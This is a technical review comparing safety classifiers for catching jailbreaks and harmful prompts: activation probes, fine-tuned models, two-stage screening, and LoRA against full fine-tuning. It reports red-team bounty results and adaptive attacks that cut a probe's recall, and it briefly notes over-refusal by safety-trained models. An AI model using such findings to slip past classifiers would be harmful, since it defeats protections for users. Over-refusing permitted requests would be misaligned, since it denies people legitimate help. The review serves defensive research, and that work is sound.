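Suppose a harmful conversation has two positions, a harmless opening with log-odds of −2 and a harmful passage with log-odds of 3. The opening gets less than 1 percent of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for continuing to score it as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any passage that the probe wrongly scores as harmful. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

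The test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in any classifier's training data. With each classifier's threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. It caught more attacks than the smaller fine-tuned model and almost as many as Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which are harder to classify, even though all the classifiers had the same false-positive rate on ordinary conversations.

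The researchers used a fine-tuned Sonnet 4's scores as training labels for the probe but didn't include that model in the results. The study therefore shows that a probe on a strong model can nearly match a smaller fine-tuned model with a tiny fraction of the compute, but not how much detection performance the probe loses by leaving Sonnet 4's features unchanged.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off on a related task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their classifiers were trained to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. This task is broader than detecting attacks because it includes ordinary requests for medical advice. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and fully fine-tuned several models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all on the same synthetic data, then tested them on six outside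 datasets.

The best probes had a higher ROC-AUC than the fine-tuned 1-billion-weight models and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but a lower one than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Llama also outperformed the larger Gemma, so backbone size alone doesn't determine the result. Probes on smaller models performed about as well as medium-sized text classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model classifier.

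McKenzie and colleagues also tested adding a little labeled data from a deployment dataset. As few as 32 examples improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Training on both the synthetic and the deployment data worked better than training on the deployment data alone. For a company that can label a few new attacks, doing so may matter more than a small difference between training methods.

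Other comparisons give no consistent ranking. Fomin's probe beat released guards on some types of attack and lost on others. The text classifiers can also make mistakes related to a document's source. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) retrained three detectors on the same data. The two fully fine-tuned encoders then flagged 39 and 47 percent of harmless Wikipedia text, while the frozen probe flagged 0.3 percent. However, the probe's backbone had 8 billion weights, and the encoders had fewer than 300 million.

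### Long inputs, conversations and better training data

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests how well probes on frozen features from Gemini 2.5 Flash detect cyberattack requests when the inputs change. It compares them with Gemini models prompted to classify the input. None of these models was fine-tuned for the task, so the study doesn't show whether training the backbone would have worked better. It does separate the effect of the probe's design from that of its training data.

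The probes learned mainly from short prompts. After the researchers thinned the training data, it contained 1,928 short attacks, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no long inputs. The tests included multi-turn attacks and long inputs, along with known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as narratives, and harmless questions about security. Even the short harmless prompts came from different Google products, with traffic from one used for training and coding requests from another used for testing.

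The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is the study's weighted average, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe in short windows | 3.0 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
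| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 1.3 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 2.0 |

In the comparison of pooling methods, scoring ten tokens at a time nearly solved the problem with long inputs. In a typical training run, the best design had a test error of 2.5 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the linear probe. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points usually reduced the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

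Probe design helped less against attacks spread over several turns. The probe with short windows still missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The moving-average probe missed only 5 percent but raised many false alarms on harmless conversations. The false-alarm rates are rough because they appear to come from only 61 conversations, each of which changes the rate by 1.6 points.

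More varied training data helped with several of these shifts. When the researchers added long inputs to the ordinary attention probe's training data, it missed fewer long attacks, multi-turn attacks and narratives. Its miss rate on narratives fell from 43.4 to 35.5 percent, although it missed slightly more known jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data. Their tests support this, but they didn't remove the multi-turn examples to measure what those contributed.

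### Combining a probe with a fine-tuned classifier

A company can combine a frozen-feature classifier with a fine-tuned one, and the pair can do better than either alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 percent of attacks. Together they miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they always miss the same attacks. A fair test of the pair requires resetting the threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same.

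*Constitutional Classifiers++* averaged the two classifiers' log-odds and set the threshold for the combined score to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. Together, the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 let through far fewer recorded attacks than either did alone. Combining the two fine-tuned models helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights using the test attacks, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

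The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with Haiku's than the two fine-tuned models' scores had with each other. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe uses different signals. *Activation Monitoring* reported in 2024 that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. McKenzie and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model could improve the combination even when it did worse than the probe.

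Something other than frozen features may explain why the errors differ. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a larger backbone than either fine-tuned model and had access to the internal state of the model producing the reply. Two fine-tuned classifiers on very different backbones might also complement each other.

Anthropic's 2025 study offers a little evidence from a shared backbone. Cunningham and colleagues used different classifiers to screen prompts for the fully trained version of the largest model. Some of these pairs did slightly better than the fully trained model alone, even though the screening classifier was weaker. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a loose first threshold remove many of the second model's false alarms while missing few attacks.

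Screening also saves most of the computing. If a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the second stage, the cost per harmless prompt is

first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost.

The second stage is the largest model, and total compute is limited to 5 percent of what that model would use alone. With the illustrative figures from the table, the retrained layer uses 4.25 percent, so it can pass on only 0.75 percent of harmless prompts. A moving-average probe uses 0.1 percent, so it can pass on 4.9 percent. The probe was the best first stage below this limit, although the retrained layer was usually the better classifier. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in test performance.

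The rule for choosing which prompts to pass from the probe to a language model has to suit real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two models' scores. This made sense in their tests, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. In deployment, almost all traffic is harmless, so the median prompt is clearly harmless and the rule would send the wrong cases to the language model.

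*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* instead uses two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score falls below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the remaining inputs to Gemini. When about 8 percent of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the saving in computing is better established than the gain in accuracy.

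In Anthropic's later production system, the probe screens every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two classifiers' log-odds, weighting the probe at 0.55 and Haiku at 0.45. In the tests on recorded attacks, a similar combination let through fewer attacks than Haiku alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

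### Attackers who adapt to the classifier

Good results on these fixed tests don't establish resistance to adaptive attacks. The red-teamers in Anthropic's 2025 study had attacked different models and knew nothing about the classifiers under test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Screening creates another risk because the stronger second classifier never processes an attack that the first one passes as harmless.

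The evidence is mixed on whether probes resist attacks better than text classifiers do. *Activation Monitoring* found probes more robust at every level of access it gave the attacker. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attack aimed at one probe reduced the probe's recall from 100 to 48 percent but hardly affected a separate text classifier. Because the attack targeted only the probe, this result provides little evidence about which kind is stronger, but it does support using two classifiers that fail in different ways.

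The researchers report that neither better designs nor more training data significantly reduced the success of adaptive attacks on Gemini, and they cite work arguing that such a reduction may be extremely difficult or even impossible.

Anthropic has tested whole systems against people trying to defeat them. Participants could earn up to $35,000 for an attack that worked across eight forbidden questions. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks, which got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute use is relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

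| System | Computing (%) | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, fine-tuned | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| One fine-tuned exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two fine-tuned stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and fine-tuned model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate of successful attacks per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it was more secure than the two fine-tuned stages. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 48 percent chance of at most one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The reduction in computation is much clearer, though the system with the probe had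 a slightly higher refusal rate than the two-stage system.

A large bounty program can miss attacks: no participant found one that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system guarded by the two fine-tuned stages, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. No participant found such an attack on the production system with the probe. Anthropic didn't run the same contest against the probe alone and against a fully fine-tuned version of its backbone, so these results can't show which training method makes a classifier harder to defeat.

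## Low-rank adaptation against full fine-tuning on prompt safety

Anthropic's comparison on one backbone covered probes, retrained layers and full fine-tuning, but not LoRA. In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the simple task of labeling a single user prompt as safe or unsafe, holding almost everything else constant. They also tested the classifiers on prompts from outside sources, which indicates how well LoRA handles unfamiliar prompts.

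### Two backbones and three kinds of answer

The two backbones are an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, with about 400 million weights each. They share the same pretraining text and recipe, so they differ only in design and in what they learned to predict.

Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to classify prompts in three ways. In the first, a new classification head turns the last token's features into a label. In the second, the decoder generates "safe" or "unsafe" using its pretrained output layer. In the third, it generates the label and then a sentence explaining it. The encoder can't generate text, so it uses only a classification head. They trained each of these four set-ups with both methods, producing eight kinds of classifier.

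Each classifier trained for one pass over the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset with human safety labels. Each kind of classifier had 15 seeds, except the two kinds that write reasons, which had nine. The researchers set the learning rates in advance, at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, because Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

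The familiar test set had 1,709 prompts from Aegis 2.0. The unfamiliar prompts came from four other collections:

- WildJailbreak, with 15,000 synthetic prompts, some plain and some rewritten as jailbreaks, including harmless ones of both kinds;
- ToxicChat, with 10,165 real user prompts;
- OR-Bench, with 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and 655 toxic ones;
- 15,140 forum prompts, with labels for whether each is a jailbreak template, not whether it is harmful.

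Aegis 2.0 already contains some jailbreak templates. WildJailbreak therefore tests how classifiers handle unfamiliar rewrites, not how they handle jailbreaks for the first time.

### The learning rate explains the gap on familiar prompts

The table gives balanced accuracy on the familiar test set, in percent. The last column gives the 90 percent interval for full fine-tuning's lead, in percentage points.

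| Set-up | LoRA | Full | Lead of full fine-tuning | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Decoder, head | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 |
| Encoder, head, tuned rates | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

At the preset rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA, except when the decoder also learned to write reasons. In the three set-ups where full fine-tuning led, the interval for the difference crossed the 2-point margin that the researchers had chosen in advance for an equivalence test, so they couldn't tell whether the lead was large enough to matter. On the encoder, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run, so a few bad runs don't explain the gap.

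The researchers then searched for better learning rates on the encoder. On validation data, LoRA scored 86 to 87 percent at rates from an eighth to half of its preset rate, 83.6 percent at the preset rate, and 68.0 percent at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning was less sensitive to the learning rate, staying near 86 or 87 percent up to its preset rate and scoring 83.2 percent at five times that rate. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rates, so both preset rates were too high, but the ten-to-one ratio between them was about right.

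LoRA's scale may be part of the reason. The preset rate comes from Biderman and colleagues, who recommend a scale of 2, but Alderete and colleagues used 16.

With both learning rates tuned, LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning, and the two were equivalent even at a margin of 1 point. Tuning raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points and reduced the standard deviation across its seeds from 2.0 to 0.65 points. The researchers ran no such search for the decoder, but they did retrain the verdict-only LoRA decoder at half its preset learning rate. This added 1.7 points, so poor tuning probably explains part of the gap there too.

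The choice of backbone mattered more than the training method. With full fine-tuning and a head, the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

The next table shows results on the outside collections at the preset learning rates. WildJailbreak and ToxicChat scores are balanced accuracy, and the OR-Bench columns give the share of prompts flagged. All figures are percentages, with standard deviations across seeds in parentheses.

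| Classifier | WildJailbreak | OR-Bench, harmless flagged | OR-Bench, toxic flagged | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 63.8 (2.9) | 37.9 (19.6) | 89.0 (7.9) | 79.1 (4.1) |
| Encoder, head, full | 69.6 (3.0) | 27.1 (8.8) | 92.7 (3.7) | 82.4 (3.8) |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 54.5 (1.5) | 61.7 (15.5) | 78.4 (11.7) | 75.4 (2.0) |
| Decoder, head, full | 56.5 (2.3) | 53.3 (15.0) | 72.4 (11.4) | 77.1 (4.2) |
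| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 55.7 (2.2) | 66.0 (15.3) | 81.8 (11.0) | 76.8 (3.3) |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 57.7 (2.4) | 45.7 (18.5) | 73.9 (15.2) | 77.8 (5.3) |
| Decoder, reason, LoRA | 69.0 (3.4) | 29.1 (14.5) | 88.4 (12.9) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| Decoder, reason, full | 68.7 (3.7) | 34.2 (12.9) | 93.0 (5.5) | 86.3 (3.2) |
| Prompted 8B model, untrained | 77.7 | 2.6 | 94.7 | 80.2 |

Alderete and colleagues don't report intervals for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on these collections, but their table contains enough to calculate them. On WildJailbreak, the fully fine-tuned encoder led the LoRA encoder by 69.6 − 63.8 = 5.8 points. With 15 seeds per method, the standard error of that difference is

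√((3.0² + 2.9²)/15) ≈ 1.08 points.

The 95 percent interval for this lead extends about 2.05 standard errors, or 2.2 points, in each direction, from 3.6 to 8.0. Chance differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain the lead.

On harmless OR-Bench prompts, the LoRA encoder's false-positive rate was 10.8 points higher. That looks like a bigger difference, but the runs varied far more:

√((8.8² + 19.6²)/15) ≈ 5.55 points.

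The multiplier rises slightly to 2.09 because the two spreads are so unequal. The interval from −0.8 to 22.4 includes zero, so the data don't establish that LoRA raises over-refusal on the encoder. The standard deviation of 19.6 points is also a practical problem, because a company that trained a single LoRA classifier this way could easily get a false-positive rate of 20 percent or 55 percent.

The table below gives the same calculation for all four set-ups. Positive numbers mean that full fine-tuning did better, which in the last column means that it flagged fewer harmless prompts. All of the intervals are calculated from the paper's rounded figures and are not reported in the paper itself.

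| Set-up | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 5.8 (3.6 to 8.0) | 3.3 (0.3 to 6.3) | 10.8 (−0.8 to 22.4) |
| Decoder, head | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 1.7 (−0.8 to 4.2) | 8.4 (−3.0 to 19.8) |
| Decoder, verdict | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) | 1.0 (−2.3 to 4.3) | 20.3 (7.6 to 33.0) |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | −0.3 (−3.9 to 3.3) | 1.8 (−3.3 to 6.9) | −5.1 (−18.8 to 8.6) |

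The intervals don't correct for making twelve comparisons, so those that barely exclude zero are weak evidence of a difference. The intervals also reflect only variation between seeds, so they don't show how the methods would compare on other collections of prompts.

At least part of the 20-point difference for the decoder that writes a verdict may arise because its fully fine-tuned version is less likely to flag any prompt, an effect that changing the threshold could reproduce. That version flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it also caught fewer toxic ones, 73.9 percent against 81.8 percent.

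The paper reports a higher ROC-AUC for the fully fine-tuned encoder than for the LoRA version on WildJailbreak (0.773 against 0.707), ToxicChat (0.925 against 0.899) and OR-Bench (0.918 against 0.869). ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks prompts and doesn't depend on a threshold, so a threshold doesn't explain the encoder's results. The two versions were level at about 0.82 on the forum prompts, but roughly a third of those prompts also appear in the training data.

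In this experiment, the method that changed more weights usually did better on unfamiliar prompts. Feature distortion predicts the opposite if LoRA preserves features better. But the LoRA encoder's learning rate lowered its validation score by 3.4 points, so the results may reflect the learning rate more than LoRA itself.

The paper and its appendices report no results on outside benchmarks at the tuned learning rates. Two findings give reason to expect LoRA to catch up. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar text tends to rise with accuracy on familiar text, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruder dimensions and more forgetting at high LoRA learning rates. But equal accuracy on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee equal accuracy elsewhere. The LoRA encoder and the LoRA decoder that writes reasons scored within 0.1 points of each other on Aegis 2.0, yet the decoder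 scored 5.2 points higher on WildJailbreak.

Alderete and colleagues kept no trained weights, so filling this gap would require retraining, which would be cheap. The original 30 encoder runs took about seven hours of GPU time, or roughly $6 at the study's average price.

### Prompts in capital letters

Changing the formatting of prompts can also reverse the ranking of low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning. Converting the familiar test prompts to capitals, which keeps their meaning but breaks the words into different tokens, lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points for every kind of classifier.

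On the encoder, full fine-tuning's lead over low-rank adaptation grew from 2.1 to 6.3 points. On the decoder with a head, full fine-tuning went from leading by 2.8 points to trailing by 2.9. In the other two decoder set-ups, the two methods ended up with almost equal scores. Eight milder changes to spacing and quotation marks never changed which method scored higher in the three set-ups without reasons.

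This test is useful because it changes only the form of the text, not the requests or labels. LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning in only one of the two backbones, the decoder, which is evidence against the idea that training fewer weights reliably protects a classifier from unfamiliar forms. These runs used the preset rates, and the study doesn't show how tuning them would have changed the results.

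### Training on a reason after the verdict

Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict produced the largest improvement on unfamiliar prompts. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a language model, wrote the reasons used for training after seeing each prompt and its human label. For a harmless question about traffic, for example, the reason describes a neutral request for public travel information.

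The decoder writes the verdict before the reason, so the reason can affect the verdict only through training. A verdict alone gives the decoder two tokens per prompt to learn from, the word and an end marker. Adding a reason raises the average to 37.

Replacing the classification head with a written verdict hardly changed accuracy for either method. Adding a reason raised accuracy on familiar prompts by 4.0 points for LoRA and 1.3 points for full fine-tuning, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Alderete and colleagues had expected written output to widen LoRA's deficit, because writing a whole sentence seemed harder for a small update to learn than choosing a label. LoRA leaves the decoder's output layer frozen, with its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it can change what the decoder writes only by changing the features that feed into that layer.

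On WildJailbreak, adding the reason raised accuracy by 13.3 points with LoRA and 11.0 points with full fine-tuning. Switching the same decoder from LoRA to full fine-tuning had raised it by only 2.0 points. With LoRA, adding the reason also cut the false-positive rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts from 66.0 to 29.1 percent and raised the share of toxic prompts caught from 81.8 to 88.4 percent. With full fine-tuning, the false-positive rate fell by 11.5 points, but results varied too much between runs to confirm the improvement.

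To find out what the reasons contribute, the researchers retrained the LoRA decoder with three substitutes for them. The first was the same sentence after every verdict, about as long as a typical reason. The second was a reason written for a different prompt with the same label, and the third was a reason written for a different prompt with any label. The table gives percentages.

| Text after the verdict | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Gain kept | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
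|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 | 0 | 66.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 78.2 | None | 58.1 |
| Another prompt's reason, any label | 80.3 | 42 | 44.3 |
| Another prompt's reason, same label | 81.1 | 60 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 100 | 29.1 |

The extra length alone didn't help, since the fixed sentence kept none of the gain. Content specific to the prompt seems to matter, because the prompt's own reason did best. More surprisingly, mismatched reasons kept about half of the gain, even though some supported the wrong label.

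The decoder memorised the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence added almost nothing to the training loss. It could never predict the randomly assigned reasons, so they kept changing the weights until training ended. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may need a lasting training signal like this more than full fine-tuning does, but they haven't tested that because they ran the substitutes only with LoRA.

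The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The gain on familiar prompts shrinks from 4.0 to 2.3 points when measured against the verdict-only LoRA decoder trained at half the preset learning rate, and nobody has retrained the version with reasons at a better rate. The substitutes also ran on a later version of the software. A systematic shift of less than half a point between software versions could change how the researchers classified each result, and their checks can't rule out a shift that small for LoRA.

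### A larger gap to a prompted model

The researchers also gave Ministral 3 8B Instruct the same test prompts, with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" but no training on the task. On familiar prompts it scored 76.8 percent, below every trained classifier and 7.8 points below the fully fine-tuned encoder.

The order reversed on WildJailbreak, where the prompted model scored 77.7 percent, 8 to 23 points higher than the trained classifiers. It flagged only 2.6 percent of harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the trained classifiers flagged 27 to 66 percent, and it still caught 94.7 percent of the toxic prompts. On ToxicChat, some trained classifiers did better than the prompted model and others did worse.

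Changing the thresholds wouldn't remove this gap. Alderete and colleagues set the threshold of each classifier with a head so that it caught the same share of harmful prompts as the prompted model. The best of these classifiers, the fully fine-tuned encoder, still flagged 20 percent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the prompted model flagged 5 percent. On harmless OR-Bench prompts, the rates were 30 percent and 2.6 percent.

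The prompted model is about 20 times as large as the classifiers and belongs to another model family, and its pretraining data may have included some of the test collections, so this result doesn't show that prompting is generally better than fine-tuning. A fairer test would also fine-tune the eight-billion-parameter model.

The training data may also have encouraged false alarms. It includes 5,000 rows that repeat unsafe prompts, which raises the unsafe share to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent in the familiar test set. The classifiers also cut off long prompts. Those with a head process only the first 256 tokens, and those that write a verdict process only the first 128. About 81 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks are longer than 128 tokens, so the classifiers that write a verdict often didn't process the end of the attack. LoRA and full fine-tuning had the same limit in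 each set-up, so the limit doesn't bias the comparison between them.

On WildJailbreak, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered less than the choice between a trained classifier and a prompted model. The fine-tuning method changed accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while the best trained classifier was 8.1 points less accurate than the prompted model. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between probes and prompted models.

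### Why earlier LoRA guards don't settle the question

Earlier studies trained guards with LoRA, but the guards they compared them with differed in more than the training method. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard for phones and other devices with little memory. It shares the chat model's weights and adds a LoRA update, which the device can switch on to get a safety score from a separate head, or off to run the chat model exactly as before. For an eight-billion-weight chat model, the guard adds about ten million weights, while a separate guard as large as the chat model would add eight billion.

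On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 30,000 prompts with replies, this LoRA guard performed about as well as a fully fine-tuned Llama Guard 2. But Llama Guard 2 was already a safety classifier before that fine-tuning, while the LoRA guard started from an ordinary chat model. The two also used different splits of the data.

The comparison on outside data has a similar problem. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the largest LoRA guard flagged 51 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 17 percent for Llama Guard 3. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to their guard learning from BeaverTails, which has a low threshold for labeling content unsafe, so the result may not mean that LoRA generalizes badly. On ToxicChat, the same LoRA guard ranked prompts slightly better than Llama Guard 3, though both did poorly.

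Their work includes one comparison with a shared backbone, an ablation in which a guard trained with LoRA did better than one with only an output head trained on the frozen chat model. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that linear probes did worse than classifiers whose features could change.

*AEGIS2.0* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues built the dataset that Alderete and colleagues later used, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with LoRA at rank 16. On outside test sets, the resulting classifier had an average F1 score of 80.8, against 76.4 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same base model. But Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on internal data, so the better score could come from the dataset.

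The paper's ablations show how much the data can matter. Human annotators had labeled each conversation as a whole, so a harmless refusal could carry an "unsafe" label because of the user's request. Ghosh and colleagues fixed this by having three language models label the replies separately. With the same training method but without those labels, the average F1 score was at least 13 points lower, about three times the gap between their guard and Llama Guard 3.

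In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ettin encoders and compared them with released guards and prompted models on unfamiliar conversations. They don't specify whether they used LoRA or trained all the weights, so their results can't separate the effects of the two methods.

### Teaching a model to refuse

LoRA has looked much better for a different task, training a chat model to refuse harmful requests itself. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. They also tried full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples added to preserve the models' other abilities. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

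| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, safety and general data | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

On one model, LoRA blocked nearly all the attacks and kept almost all of the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone blocked even more attacks but ruined the model's general knowledge score. Full fine-tuning had a larger advantage in blocking attacks on the other two models, where 7 to 8 percent of attacks still succeeded after LoRA training and almost none did after full fine-tuning.

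These results don't show which method would train a better safety classifier. A model that refuses every request would let no attack through, just as a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Mou and colleagues note that the models trained on safety data alone often refused harmless instructions, so part of full fine-tuning's success may have been indiscriminate refusal. Losing general knowledge also matters more in a chat model than in a separate safety classifier.

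Their measurements of the features are more relevant. LoRA usually changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but it moved the features of harmless prompts less and those of jailbreaks more. The same pattern would help a classifier by making the two groups easier to separate, but it is unknown whether a classifier trained with LoRA would show it.

Mou and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the update's input directions with the strongest ones in the original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with other abilities.

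The low similarity may partly result from how LoRA is initialized. The matrix A starts with random values, and every input direction of the update is a combination of A's rows. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so if A barely changed during training, the update would look nearly orthogonal to the original weights whatever the task. But initialization can't fully explain the result, because LoRA updates trained on code and finance overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did.
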